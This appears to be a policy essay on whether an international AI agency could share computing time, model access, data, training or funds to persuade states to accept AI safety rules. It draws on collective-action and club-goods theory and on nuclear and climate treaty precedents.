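# Sharing the benefits of AI through an international agency as an incentive for states to cooperate

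## What benefit sharing and a peace dividend mean

International AI benefit sharing means deliberate efforts to widen or speed up other countries' access to the economic and social gains from artificial intelligence. Some proposals offer these benefits in exchange for cooperation on safety. In the simplest version, a state that does not build the most advanced AI accepts common safety rules, which might require it to open its large data centres to inspectors or forbid companies on its territory to train models above an agreed size. In return, an international agency gives it things it would struggle to provide for itself, such as the use of advanced models, computing time or money. The states that do build advanced AI also benefit, because there is one fewer country where someone could develop a dangerous system outside the rules.

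*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes an early and fairly bare form of benefit sharing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of task.) The signatories would observe a moratorium while a multinational body carried on the most advanced research, and some mechanism would distribute the benefits among the members, most of which would have no access to the laboratory. The case for joining is based on economic benefits and greater global safety. States used this kind of incentive before AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, finds that such agreements often offer clear benefits to give states a reason to join or to stay.

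### Leading and non-leading states

The bargain makes sense only because a few countries hold most of what the others want. Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the moment, takes very large numbers of specialised chips. The computing power of those chips, or "compute", is one of the main inputs, alongside data and engineers. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the United States had 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The computing figures would not include secret government clusters, but there would have to be many of them to change the distribution much.

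A leading state is one that hosts developers of the most advanced models, at present chiefly the United States and China. Every other state is non-leading. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a January 2025 report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), draws much the same distinction. It adds that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were also pursuing frontier capabilities and could eventually make their host countries leading states.

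"Non-leading" covers Japan and Germany as well as Malawi. A safety agreement has to include such rich states as well as the poorer countries that much of the writing on benefit sharing rightly focuses on. A dangerous model is more likely to emerge in a rich state with engineers, capital and spare electricity than in a poor one. Rich states also need less help, so the states whose restraint matters most may be the hardest to attract with shared benefits. But the United Nations panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

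### What counts as benefit sharing, and why anyone would do it

Dennis and colleagues define benefit sharing as "efforts to support and accelerate" other countries' access to the benefits of AI, whether economic or more broadly social. The word "efforts" excludes benefits that spread only as a side effect of business, as when OpenAI opens its chatbot to a new country because it wants customers there.

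The word "benefits" matters as well, because a country can have access to a model and get very little from it. The United Nations panel describes a chain that runs from the technology to access, then to adoption in firms and public services, then to uneven spread across the economy, and finally to economic results. Its health example comes from India, where AI helped screen over 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Combined with an existing care network that provided follow-up treatment, the screening saved thousands from preventable blindness. Without that network, the same software would have produced little more than diagnoses. An agency that promised benefits but provided only access to models would disappoint many of its members.

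The definition of benefit sharing does not require the recipient to do anything in return. Exchanging benefits for cooperation depends on one of several kinds of benefit sharing, called conditional access, in which the recipient keeps access only while it follows agreed rules.

Dennis and colleagues sort the motives for benefit sharing into three groups: inclusive economic growth, technological self-determination, and geopolitical aims, which include cooperation on AI safety. To see how much these differ, suppose the United States pays for five years of computing time on an American company's servers for Kenya's universities and health ministry.

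As a contribution to growth, the grant succeeds if clinics treat more patients and firms produce more. Who owns the servers hardly matters.

How a country uses shared AI benefits matters a great deal for its self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues define as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own people's values and interests, without undue outside control. Kenyan researchers might spend the five years training models for Swahili and gain skills they would keep after the support ended. Or the health ministry might build its patient records around a foreign model, then lose support in the sixth year because the US government was no longer interested. Dennis and colleagues warn that a recipient that had planned on the benefits and then lost them could end up more vulnerable than it was at the start.

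An American official with geopolitical aims might value the grant for four other reasons. It could persuade Kenya to sign a safety agreement, with the computing time continuing for as long as Kenya complied. It could make a costly race to build a domestic frontier model look less worthwhile. It could fund software that detects cyberattacks or new pathogens before they cross borders. It could also keep Chinese suppliers out of an African market, which would do nothing for safety. Dennis and colleagues class all four aims as geopolitical and find signs of strategic interest from both China and the United States: "shared benefits" is one of three principles in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI.

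The American official wants the company to be able to switch off the servers because this helps ensure the rules are kept, while the Kenyan official fears that it would leave his country dependent. Any agency that ran such a programme would face the same disagreement. Winning cooperation is a geopolitical motive for sharing benefits, but the states that have to be persuaded will mostly care about growth and self-determination.

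### Two meanings of "peace dividend"

The phrase "peace dividend" comes from arguments about military budgets. Popik's *Peace Dividend* reproduces the Oxford English Dictionary's entry, which defines it as public money that may become available for other purposes when defence spending falls. Most people now associate the phrase with the end of the Cold War, but the entry quotes a much earlier use, in *Fortune* magazine in June 1968.

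World military spending fell from a peak of $995 billion in 1987 to $767 billion in 1994, at 1991 prices, according to *Structural Adjustment for the Transition to Disarmament* (1995), a paper from UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had calculated the peace dividend by subtracting each year's spending from the 1987 level and adding up the differences. The annual difference grew from $25 billion in 1988 to $228 billion in 1994, for a total of $933 billion over the seven years.

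That $933 billion is the difference between what governments spent and what they would have spent if the 1987 level had persisted, not money that anyone held. The size of the dividend therefore depends on what spending is assumed to have been otherwise. The IMF (1997) estimated the dividend for 1995 alone at about $345 billion if military spending would otherwise have kept its 1990 share of GDP, and at as much as $720 billion if it would have kept its 1985 share.

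Little of the saving reached poor countries. UNDP wanted some of it to, and its *Human Development Report 1994* proposed a global human security fund that would capture the future peace dividend. But FAO's *Tapping the peace dividend* reports that most of the savings in the United States went towards the budget deficit. According to UNCTAD, the main Western donor countries reduced military spending by a cumulative $207.4 billion between 1987 and 1993 and raised aid by a cumulative $31.2 billion, about 15% of the saving. Even so, their aid fell as a share of national income, from 0.34% in 1988 to 0.29% in 1994. Governments also had to pay first for retraining workers, converting factories and cleaning up polluted sites. The United Nations' *Assessing the peace dividend resulting from the end of the cold war* (1995) spoke of "considerable disillusion".

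Applied to AI, "peace dividend" can mean two things that are easily confused. It can mean the chips, electricity, money and engineers' time that governments and companies save when they stop trying to outrun one another. It can also mean the medical tools, crop forecasts and other peaceful uses of AI that an agency could share. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan that shows how one can come without the other. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and halt the advance of dangerous capabilities, which ought to free resources. The coalition would also preserve access to safe AI applications, but these already exist.

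There would be savings only if the leading states agreed to stop racing, and only for as long as they kept to the agreement. The Cold War experience suggests two further problems. First, the size of the savings would depend on a guess about what the states and companies in the race would otherwise have spent, and governments could argue about that guess for years. Second, companies would hold much of the money. Cold War defence budgets were public, so finance ministries could redirect them, although few chose to send much abroad. In AI, the private sector produced 91% of notable models in 2025, by the United Nations panel's count. A company that cancelled an expensive training run would not owe the savings to other countries, so a government would have to tax the company or the company would have to give the money away.

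Applications are different because people already use them without a treaty. Dennis and colleagues note that OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude were available in most countries in January 2025. In their summary of the GovAI report, Clare, Manning and Dennis add that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. This benefits users but weakens the bargain, since a state that already has the applications has less reason to accept rules to get them. An agreement might even delay new applications, if it included a halt on the more capable models needed for them.

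### Trade, aid and arms control

AI's benefits already cross borders by other routes. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) separates passive distribution through markets from deliberate mechanisms such as the Windfall Clause, a proposed commitment by AI companies to give away part of any extraordinary profits. In practice, trade and sharing overlap. Clare and colleagues count lower prices in poorer regions and government export finance as ways of sharing access, but both also help suppliers sell products. A rough test for distinguishing sharing from trade is whether the supplier would have done the same thing for profit alone.

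Development aid and benefit sharing overlap almost completely when the motive is growth. A grant for data centres in a poor country, for example, is both. Aid often carries conditions, but in the cooperation bargain the condition is a promise about how the recipient will develop, use or police AI, and the donor gives partly for its own safety.

In arms control, each side gives something up because the other does, and the main reward is the rival's restraint. That can work between two states with arsenals. But a state with no frontier AI developers gets much of the protection from American and Chinese restraint whether or not it signs anything, so that restraint gives it little reason to accept inspections itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats risk reduction as the main purpose of an agreement and lists further incentives that researchers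 have proposed to attract signatories. Benefit sharing is one of them, though the review adds that it has other uses.

### The nuclear model and the premises of the argument

Many of these proposals borrow from the governance of nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, helps states use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and inspects nuclear material to check that none goes into weapons. Law and Ho draw lessons for AI from this dual mission to promote and to control. In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts", and the United Nations Secretary-General soon supported the idea, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts.

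The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, which are inspections, accounting for nuclear material and other checks. In exchange, it offers them access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate on disarmament.

Whether an AI agency could make a similar deal depends on five premises. Any of them could be false even if the others are true, and some of these failures would be worse than others.

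1. The benefits are excludable, so that suppliers can withhold them from states that stay out. This is true of some AI and false of the rest: OpenAI shuts out Chinese users, while anyone can run the openly licensed models of the Chinese company DeepSeek, as Fortune (2026) points out. Where the premise fails, sharing may still do a lot of good, but it gives nobody a reason to sign.

2. The benefits, less the cost of keeping the rules, are worth more than the outside option: whatever the state could get from the market, from a rival supplier or from its own laboratories. Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that market forces will spread AI so widely and quickly that benefit sharing becomes redundant.

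3. The benefits are separable from dangerous capability. Much of AI is dual-use, usable for both civilian and harmful purposes. If this premise fails the agency does active damage, because it spreads the thing it exists to contain.

4. The benefits keep coming for as long as the recipient complies. This sits uneasily with excludability, since a supplier that can cut off a rule-breaker can also cut off a state that has kept every rule.

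5. States accept the terms of the body that does the distributing. Powerful countries could use benefit sharing to press weaker ones into policies against their own interests, as Dennis and colleagues warn, and a government that expects this may prefer to stay outside and manage with less.

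## What an agency could share

The type of benefit mostly determines whether a supplier can withhold it or take it back. A supplier can easily keep chips from a country but would struggle to recover them after delivery, and it can't withhold a model that anyone can download for free. Dennis and colleagues sort the benefits into development resources (the chips, computing time, data and skills used to build or adapt AI), access to finished systems, and a share of the money made from AI.

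An agency would have to acquire each kind of benefit, decide who gets it and deliver it. The benefit's value as a bargaining tool depends partly on whether the agency can withhold it from states that do not join and stop supplying states that break the rules. It also depends on whether the benefit is useful to countries short of electricity, connectivity or skills.

The last question rules out more than one might expect. Dennis and colleagues report that about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access, and that only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023. Almost a third of the region's rural schools lack reliable electricity, according to World Bank findings in The Corner's *World Bank sees AI as opportunity for developing countries to accelerate growth*. Many governments are unprepared too. The UN Secretary-General's report *Innovative voluntary financing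 options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) finds that 59% of member states had no national AI strategy in 2024, including 84% of the least developed countries.

### Chips, computing time, data and training

An agency could buy chips and ship them to its members. Dennis and colleagues expect this to conflict with the interests of leading states, which want the chips themselves and in some cases control who else may have them. An agency could more easily share the use of chips that stay where they are. Member states could fund a common centre, as European governments did at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or the agency could rent time from cloud companies. The United Nations report suggests that companies could supply computing credits at cost, or below market rates, in return for a foothold in new markets. It also suggests a matching service to pair each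 offer with a country that has asked for it.

The agency would then invite applications and rank them. Dennis and colleagues mention two possible criteria: where the applicants are, and whether their work would benefit poorer countries. An agency that wanted cooperation on safety would also consider whether the applicant's government had accepted the common rules and was following them. Successful applicants would get an account they could use remotely. Skilled teams could take machines with no software installed and set them up as they liked. Others would do better with ready-made tools that hide the technical details but give them less freedom.

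Remote computing time is a good bargaining tool because the agency can refuse it to non-members and cut off a member within the hour. The recipient also doesn't need to power a data centre. But computing time is worth little to a country that lacks engineers to use it or data for them to work on. Dennis and colleagues point out that supplying a large amount of one resource alone may achieve very little.

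Data would be very useful to share but nearly impossible to withhold from non-members. The agency could pay people to record and transcribe speech, for example, or to label photographs of diseased crops, and then publish the results. According to Gates Foundation figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world's venture capital now goes to AI* (2026), leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% of the time in Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. A farm advice line cannot run on software that makes this many errors. But once the recordings are public, every country can use them. The agency could instead put the data in a trust that licenses them to developers and collects part of the revenue. Even then, a company that had trained a system on Yoruba recordings would presumably sell it to any Yoruba speakers, whether or not they live in a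 member state.

The agency would train people by funding university courses, research posts and technical centres, and would choose the students or let governments choose them. It could stop paying if a government broke the rules, but it could not take back training already given. The larger worry is that graduates will leave, in which case the agency might end up subsidising employers abroad. Dennis and colleagues note that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were reportedly still there in 2022. They argue that training has to come with attractive jobs at home, and the United Nations report likewise suggests incentives for graduates to stay.

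### Access to finished systems

A country can use an AI model without building one. Its people can use a finished application, such as a chatbot. Its hospitals and firms can connect their own software to a model that runs on the supplier's computers, an arrangement called hosted access. Its engineers can also download a model's published parameters, called open weights, and run the model on their own machines.

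An agency would negotiate hosted access with the companies that sell it. It could ask for free quotas or buy access in bulk with donors' money. Donors subsidise vaccines for lower-income countries in roughly this way through Gavi, the vaccine alliance. The agency would divide the total among members by population, by income or project by project, and then issue accounts with spending limits to ministries, universities and firms.

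Price is a barrier for individuals. A ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, and Dennis and colleagues calculate that a year's subscription was at least 20% of average annual income in low-income countries. Lower prices for poorer countries would help, but a customer in Paris could route his connection through Mali and pay the Malian price. An agency would have less of this trouble if it gave accounts to hospitals and universities than if it discounted subscriptions for individuals.

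Governments already finance access to AI when it helps their own exporters, though some of this is closer to trade than to sharing. The Export-Import Bank of the United States authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 so that other countries could buy American AI technology. The United Arab Emirates launched a much larger initiative for Africa, worth $1 billion, in November 2025. A year later, an official said that about 10% of the money was being deployed, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026). The fund's inquiries came from Emirati exporters looking for finance, and the export office involved can lend to governments that buy Emirati products.

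Hosted access is the easiest benefit to control. The supplier knows who holds each account, can limit what the account does and can close it, so a recipient may hesitate to build a public service on hosted access. Open weights don't give the supplier this control. An agency could pay a developer to release a model, or commission one, and recipients could then alter the model and run it independently for as long as their hardware lasted. But non-members could do the same, and nobody could recall the copies from a government that broke the rules or from a criminal.

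Neither form alone does much for a village without a signal. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that reach people through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. It argues that developing countries can benefit without building enormous general-purpose models, but that they must adapt imported tools to local languages, institutions and data. An agency following this advice would spend less on access to models and more on people to adapt the tools.

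### Money, and the proposed UN fund

Money is the most flexible benefit, because the recipient can spend it on computing time, AI subscriptions or a generator. The harder part is raising it, which an agency could do in three main ways.

Governments could tax AI profits and pass some of the revenue on as aid, but their record on aid is discouraging. Dennis and colleagues point out that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. Companies could also promise a share of their future profits. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with any excess going to a non-profit organisation, but Dennis and colleagues cite reports that it was planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors. They found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold.

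The third route is equity. A public body or a group of governments would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Payouts would grow with the industry, so they would be largest when AI was making the most money and perhaps causing the most disruption. Someone would have to pay for the shares, and a meaningful stake would be expensive at 2026 prices.

The United Nations report contains the most detailed plan for a fund. Governments and philanthropies would contribute to the fund voluntarily. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies, representatives of the recipients and other parties would guide it, and independent technical panels would assess proposals. Grants would go first to countries the report calls tier 0, which have weak electricity and internet connections, hardly any AI expertise and few usable data sets. The aim is to move a group of them to tier 1 within two to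 four years. Tier 1 countries have some basic computing capacity in their universities or government institutions, a small pool of AI professionals and early trials in fields such as health and farming.

Payments could depend on results. The report's model is the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has disbursed more than $65 billion since 2002 and releases money as countries meet agreed targets. An AI fund would replace the health targets with milestones in AI capacity.

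For extra income, the report suggests that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of relevant transactions. To raise $3 billion at those rates, the platforms would have to include between $6 trillion and $30 trillion of transactions. The report's precedent, a charge on airline tickets for the health agency Unitaid, has raised just over $2.5 billion since 2006. At that pace, raising $3 billion would take more than 20 years.

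Bonds would provide money faster. Under the scheme that finances Gavi, donor countries make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, the World Bank sells bonds against those pledges, and Gavi can spend the proceeds at once. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. But an agency that wanted to use money to reward good behaviour could not withhold in later years what it had already spent in the first ones.

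UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, raised the idea at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He set a target of $3 billion, the top of the range in his report, to pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and what he called inclusive ecosystems. According to Anews, he said the sum was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company.

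After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. The whole $3 billion UN fund would be about 0.4% of that, or slightly less now that Amazon and Alphabet have raised their plans. Divided equally among the 92 states that the United Nations classes as vulnerable, the fund would provide about $33 million each, to last several years.

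The fund still did not exist in July 2026, when the South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) called for "the establishment of the proposed Global Fund on AI". Any pledges from governments or companies since then have attracted little notice. Donors have preferred their own programmes. In September the Gates Foundation committed $1 billion over two years, including about $400 million for health and $400 million for education, according to 24 Chasa's *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, which cited the Associated Press. In October the African Development Bank and UNDP began to carry out their "AI 10 Billion Initiative", starting with five countries, according to Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*. These programmes may well do as much good as a UN fund would, but they leave gaps between them, and an agency cannot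 offer other organisations' money to states in return for signing an agreement.

As designed, the UN fund would not secure cooperation on safety either. Its milestones concern what a country can do with AI, and its first recipients would be the states least able to build anything dangerous. An agency could copy the fund's structure and add a safety condition to each payment, but it would need far more money to interest a country such as South Korea.

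| What the agency shares | Can it exclude non-members? | Can it withdraw the benefit later? | Use to a country short of power, connectivity or skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips shipped abroad | Yes | No | Low: they need steady power and engineers |
| Time at a shared computing centre | Yes | Yes, at once | Fairly low: no local data centre, but a connection and engineers |
| Published data sets | No | No | High, once someone has built a tool with them |
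| Training | Yes | Future courses only | High, if the graduates stay |
| Hosted model access | Yes, unless a similar open model exists | Yes, at once | Moderate: better where it works through basic phones |
| Open weights | No | No | Fairly low without hardware and engineers |
| Grants in instalments | Yes | Future instalments only | High: they can pay for electricity and wages |

### A health ministry with three offers

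Suppose a low-income country has 1,000 rural clinics, and an agency offers its health ministry help worth about $33 million, the equal share worked out above. The ministry can take it as hosted access to an advanced model, as a share of a regional computing centre, or as cash.

Hosted access is cheap. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. In January 2025, sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and receiving a million back cost about $18, according to Dennis and colleagues. If each clinic sees 50 patients a day, 300 days a year, the clinics will handle 15 million visits a year. A nurse who describes a patient's symptoms and reads the model's advice might use a thousand tokens each way, which costs less than two cents. The whole country would pay about $270,000 a year, so the $33 million would last more than a century. Even if long patient records made each visit ten times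 as expensive, the money would last 12 years.

The ministry could probably find $270,000 without joining an agency. Its main difficulty is that many of the clinics could not use the model. If they resemble the region's rural schools, more than two-thirds of which lack secure internet access, fewer than 330 of the 1,000 could connect reliably. Even in those clinics, the software might not work in the language patients speak.

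With a share of a regional computing centre, engineers at the national university could adapt an open model to local speech and to the drugs that clinics stock, and patient records could stay within the region. This would take years, and it depends on the university having such engineers. The ministry very likely has none. For countries at this stage, the United Nations report favours a small amount of local computing supplemented by cloud services, with more local computing as their needs grow.

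If the agency gave cash, each clinic would get about $33,000. That could pay for solar panels, phones, an internet connection and several weeks of training, and still cover model access. But a government could also divert the money to its general budget, so the agency would want to pay in instalments and check the clinics between payments. Donors also seem to think that clinics need more than model access. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI have committed $50 million to train health workers in clinics in Rwanda, 24 Chasa reports, and plan to extend the pilot to other African countries.

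If the ministry could choose freely, it should take the cash. The agency might prefer to give hosted access, because it can switch that off. But hosted access costs only $270,000 a year, so a threat to withdraw it will not keep a government to a treaty, though a threat to withhold the next $8 million might.

### Whether markets and open models make sharing redundant

The most serious objection to benefit sharing is that markets may make it redundant, and the low price of hosted access supports this objection. Prices per token have fallen quickly, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. On that estimate, a state that refused to sign a safety agreement would lose very little, because it could match members' access within about four months without admitting inspectors.

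The World Bank estimates that AI could make 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries significantly more productive, compared with 18.7% in high-income countries, The Corner reports. Only 4.5% of jobs in the poorer countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in the richer ones. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, said that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit, according to Daily Sabah's *AI gives lifeline to developing nations in weak growth era*.

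These figures describe what could happen if the tools worked and people could reach them. The Bank's claim that developing countries could achieve a century of progress in a decade depends on quick action on electricity, connectivity and skills. The IMF is much more cautious. In July 2026 it said that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over the next ten years, or roughly 0.4% a year, "under the right circumstances", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs of the July 2026 dialogue concluded that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries benefit, and that they wanted countries to build "capacity, not access alone".

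So the objection succeeds against sharing access to ordinary models, but it is much weaker against the other kinds of sharing. At least three things remain scarce despite markets and free downloads.

The first is large-scale computing. Downloading an open model is free, but running it for millions of people requires chips, and training a new one requires far more. So little computing power exists outside the United States and China that most governments cannot easily get enough at a price they would consider paying. An agency could restrict a shared computing centre to its members, and states would still need the computing four months later, when the next open model came out.

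Restricted models are also scarce. Dennis and colleagues expect that companies may not share their most capable systems where exclusive access gives them an advantage, and a government may forbid them to share on security grounds. The harm from a four-month lag depends on the use. A farmer will hardly notice that his weather forecast comes from an older model, but a national bank that has to find the holes in its software before attackers do could suffer a good deal if the attackers have a newer one. The lag is also an average over recent releases, and it will stay short only while some developers keep publishing strong models. Dennis and colleagues think this may depend on the market remaining competitive as development costs rise. A safety agreement that restricted the publication of dangerous models would deliberately lengthen the lag. That would make hosted access more valuable to members,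 though non-members could fairly complain that they now had to join the agency to get something they used to get for free.

The third thing an agency could share is local adaptation. Companies have little commercial reason to build a speech system for a small language whose speakers have little money, and demand may be too low to attract anyone else. The Gates Foundation has set aside about $100 million for data sets in poorly served languages, which suggests that it does not expect the market to provide them. An agency could do a lot of good with this work, probably more per dollar than with anything else on the list. But the work would give it little bargaining power, because a working speech model for Yoruba is useful to every Yoruba speaker and easy to copy.

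An agency can withhold two scarce resources, large-scale computing and restricted models. These appeal most to countries that already have the power stations and engineers to use them, which are also the countries where someone might build a dangerous system. The agency would do better to offer the poorest states money in instalments, and its main difficulty would be finding donors.

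## Why shared benefits could persuade a state to join

If a safety agreement stops American and Chinese companies from training a model that could help someone make a pathogen, people in Brazil are safer whether or not Brazil has signed it. Signing would make them only slightly safer, and Brazil would have to admit inspectors and might lose some investment. Its government could reasonably decide to stay out and benefit from other countries' restrictions. Sharing benefits is one way to deal with this free-rider problem.

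### Free riders and selective incentives

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that rational, self-interested members of a large group, such as a trade union or farm lobby, won't contribute to a shared goal even if they agree on how to achieve it. Each member would give up his own time or money but receive only a tiny fraction of what his contribution achieves, and he benefits from the others' contributions whether or not he contributes.

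Small groups are better at acting together than large ones. One member may gain enough to be willing to pay for everything himself. Even if nobody is, the members of a fairly small group notice when one of them stops contributing, and they can bargain over who pays. In a large group nobody notices, so nobody reacts. Olson concluded that large groups act together only if someone coerces the members or rewards each of them separately for contributing. He called these punishments and rewards selective incentives. A reward has to be worth more to the member than his share of the cost. Olson thought large lobbying organisations get their members through their other activities rather than their lobbying.

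An AI agency could recruit states in much the same way. A government might join to get computing time and accept the safety rules as a condition of membership.

The United States and China are a small group in Olson's sense. Each watches the other closely, and either might restrict its own developers without a deal if it feared their work enough. Most of the other 190 or so states are more like members of a large group, since a decision by Malawi to stay out, for example, would hardly affect US policy. Some also have a reason to stay out. Dennis and colleagues point out that states with less advanced AI sectors may fear that the rules would hold back an industry they hope to build.

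Within a country, the government can solve such problems by taxing everyone, but nobody can tax states. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty has to be self-enforcing because no third party can effectively enforce agreements between countries. Each state must find it worthwhile to sign and to keep complying.

### Club goods and side payments

A reward is selective only if the agency can keep it from outsiders. *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (Buchanan, 1965) analysed goods that a limited group can share, such as a swimming pool. A family that can't afford its own pool might share one with its neighbours. Each new family lowers the others' bills but makes the pool more crowded. The club reaches its ideal size when the saving from one more family just offsets the extra crowding. Economists now use the term "club good" for something that members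 can share and deny to everyone else.

A shared computing centre is a club good, meaning that its members share it and can exclude others. It would fill up quickly, because Ghana cannot use an hour of machine time that Kenya is using. One state's benefit from safety, by contrast, does not reduce another's. Buchanan notes that any group of limited size is too small for a purely public good, since the members lose nothing by letting in one more contributor. An AI agency would therefore want every state in the safety agreement, but the existing users of its computers might prefer to keep newcomers out. Each member's share of computing time would shrink unless the agency bought more chips as its membership grew.

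The agency could also use side payments, which are transfers from some parties to others that make an agreement worth joining. Barrett accepts that if cooperation produces a total gain, the right payments can leave every country better off than it would be without a treaty. But he doubts that they can produce much more cooperation. He writes that when a treaty has to enforce itself, payments alone have "virtually no effect" on how much cooperation states can sustain. The donors have a free-rider problem of their own, because each would prefer that others pay. Japan, for example, might want Kenya to join but want another country to fund the payment.

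A more recent model, in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency* (Dutta and Mateen, 2025), gives results more favorable to payments. Without transfers, a climate club in the model can have at most three members. If members can make voluntary payments to non-members, the club grows to half of all countries, or about 95 today. If non-members can pay as well, full participation becomes possible.

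Both results come from models of environmental treaties, and AI differs in ways that probably favour payments. There would be few large donors, perhaps only two, and each would notice if the other stopped paying. Some benefits, such as model access for rural clinics, would cost so little that no donor would bother to avoid paying for them. But the two obvious donors are rivals, and each might prefer to spend the money on gaining allies for itself.

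### When joining is worth it

A simple condition combines these considerations. Let *r* be the value to a state of the extra safety that its own joining causes, *s* the value of the shared benefits it would lose by staying out, *c* the cost of complying with the rules, and *o* the state's outside option. The state joins if

r + s − c ≥ o

A state benefits from the safety that other states produce whether or not it joins the agency, so that safety gives it no incentive to join. The same is true of an open model that anyone can download, however useful it is.

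Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* = 1, *s* = 7, *c* = 5 and *o* = 2. Joining is worth 1 + 7 − 5 = 3, which is more than 2, so the state joins. If a rival supplier then makes a better offer that raises *o* to 4, joining is still worth only 3, and the state stays out until the agency raises *s* to 8.

For most states *r* is close to zero. Negotiators can try to raise it by having the agreement take effect only once enough states have ratified it, so that one refusal might block it. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had such a rule, but according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008), it did little to change what countries did.

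The agency cannot set *s* and *c* independently either, because stricter rules call for larger rewards. Dennis and colleagues worry about conditions that bar a recipient from developing competing models or tie it to one company's cloud. Such conditions might suit the supplier, but a government that cares about self-determination would see them as a serious drawback.

The benefit of staying out can rise or fall as other states join. Barrett describes what climate negotiators call leakage, in which carbon-intensive industry shifts from countries that cut their emissions to countries that don't. Likewise, if most states limited the training of dangerous models, the few that didn't could attract developers and investment, which would make staying out more rewarding as the agreement grew.

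Trade restrictions, by contrast, can make joining more attractive as more states join. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues for an organisation that would certify states that meet international standards. To be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, so each new member would leave outsiders with fewer trading partners. Barrett explains that sanctions of this kind make joining resemble a coordination game, in which each country wants to join once enough others have. States may still be tempted to skimp on safety work after joining.

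In the illustration, lowering *o* from 4 to 3 would recruit the state just as well as raising *s* from 7 to 8. Raising *s* requires the agency to deliver a benefit every year, whereas a threat that lowers *o* does not have to be carried out if it works. Barrett's example is a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) over tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002. A WTO panel ruled against the United States, and the European Union prepared tariffs of its own on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. Neither side thought of leaving the WTO, because members get low trade barriers that the others could deny to an outsider, which is also a very strong selective incentive.

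A threat to withhold a benefit works only if the supplier would be willing to withhold it. Dennis and colleagues note that the United States shares satellite-tracking data with China because it wants to prevent collisions in orbit. It would gain nothing by stopping. Software that detects new pathogens is probably similar because a leading state would want every country to have it, including non-members. The state should therefore share the software freely and not expect countries to join in return.

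### What states can give in return

Buchanan developed his theory of clubs partly to let each person pay an individual price for a shared good, according to *Retrospectives*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. States in an AI agreement would contribute mostly through restraint, and some could contribute far more than others.

Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates host companies that are trying to reach the frontier. Their governments can keep training runs below an agreed size and open laboratories to inspectors. A leading state might offer a great deal in return, because a dangerous model built in Paris could do as much harm as one built in California, and because its own companies would have one fewer competitor. But France would give up a chance of industrial and military power, and it has its own engineers, capital and nuclear electricity, so both *c* and *o*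 are high. Computing credits are therefore unlikely to persuade it to join.

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US government might use AI's benefits strategically, Justen (2024) suggests that a state asked to sacrifice something as important as its own advanced AI programme may want power as well as benefits. It might want a copy of the most advanced model's weights, or a veto over how the model is developed and used. Justen calls this power-sharing, because it changes the balance between the two states, but admits that the line between sharing power and sharing benefits is not sharp. Some options fall between the two and would require less of the leading state. It could let other states add their own tests to the ones its models must undergo, or invite their scientists to join its safety research.

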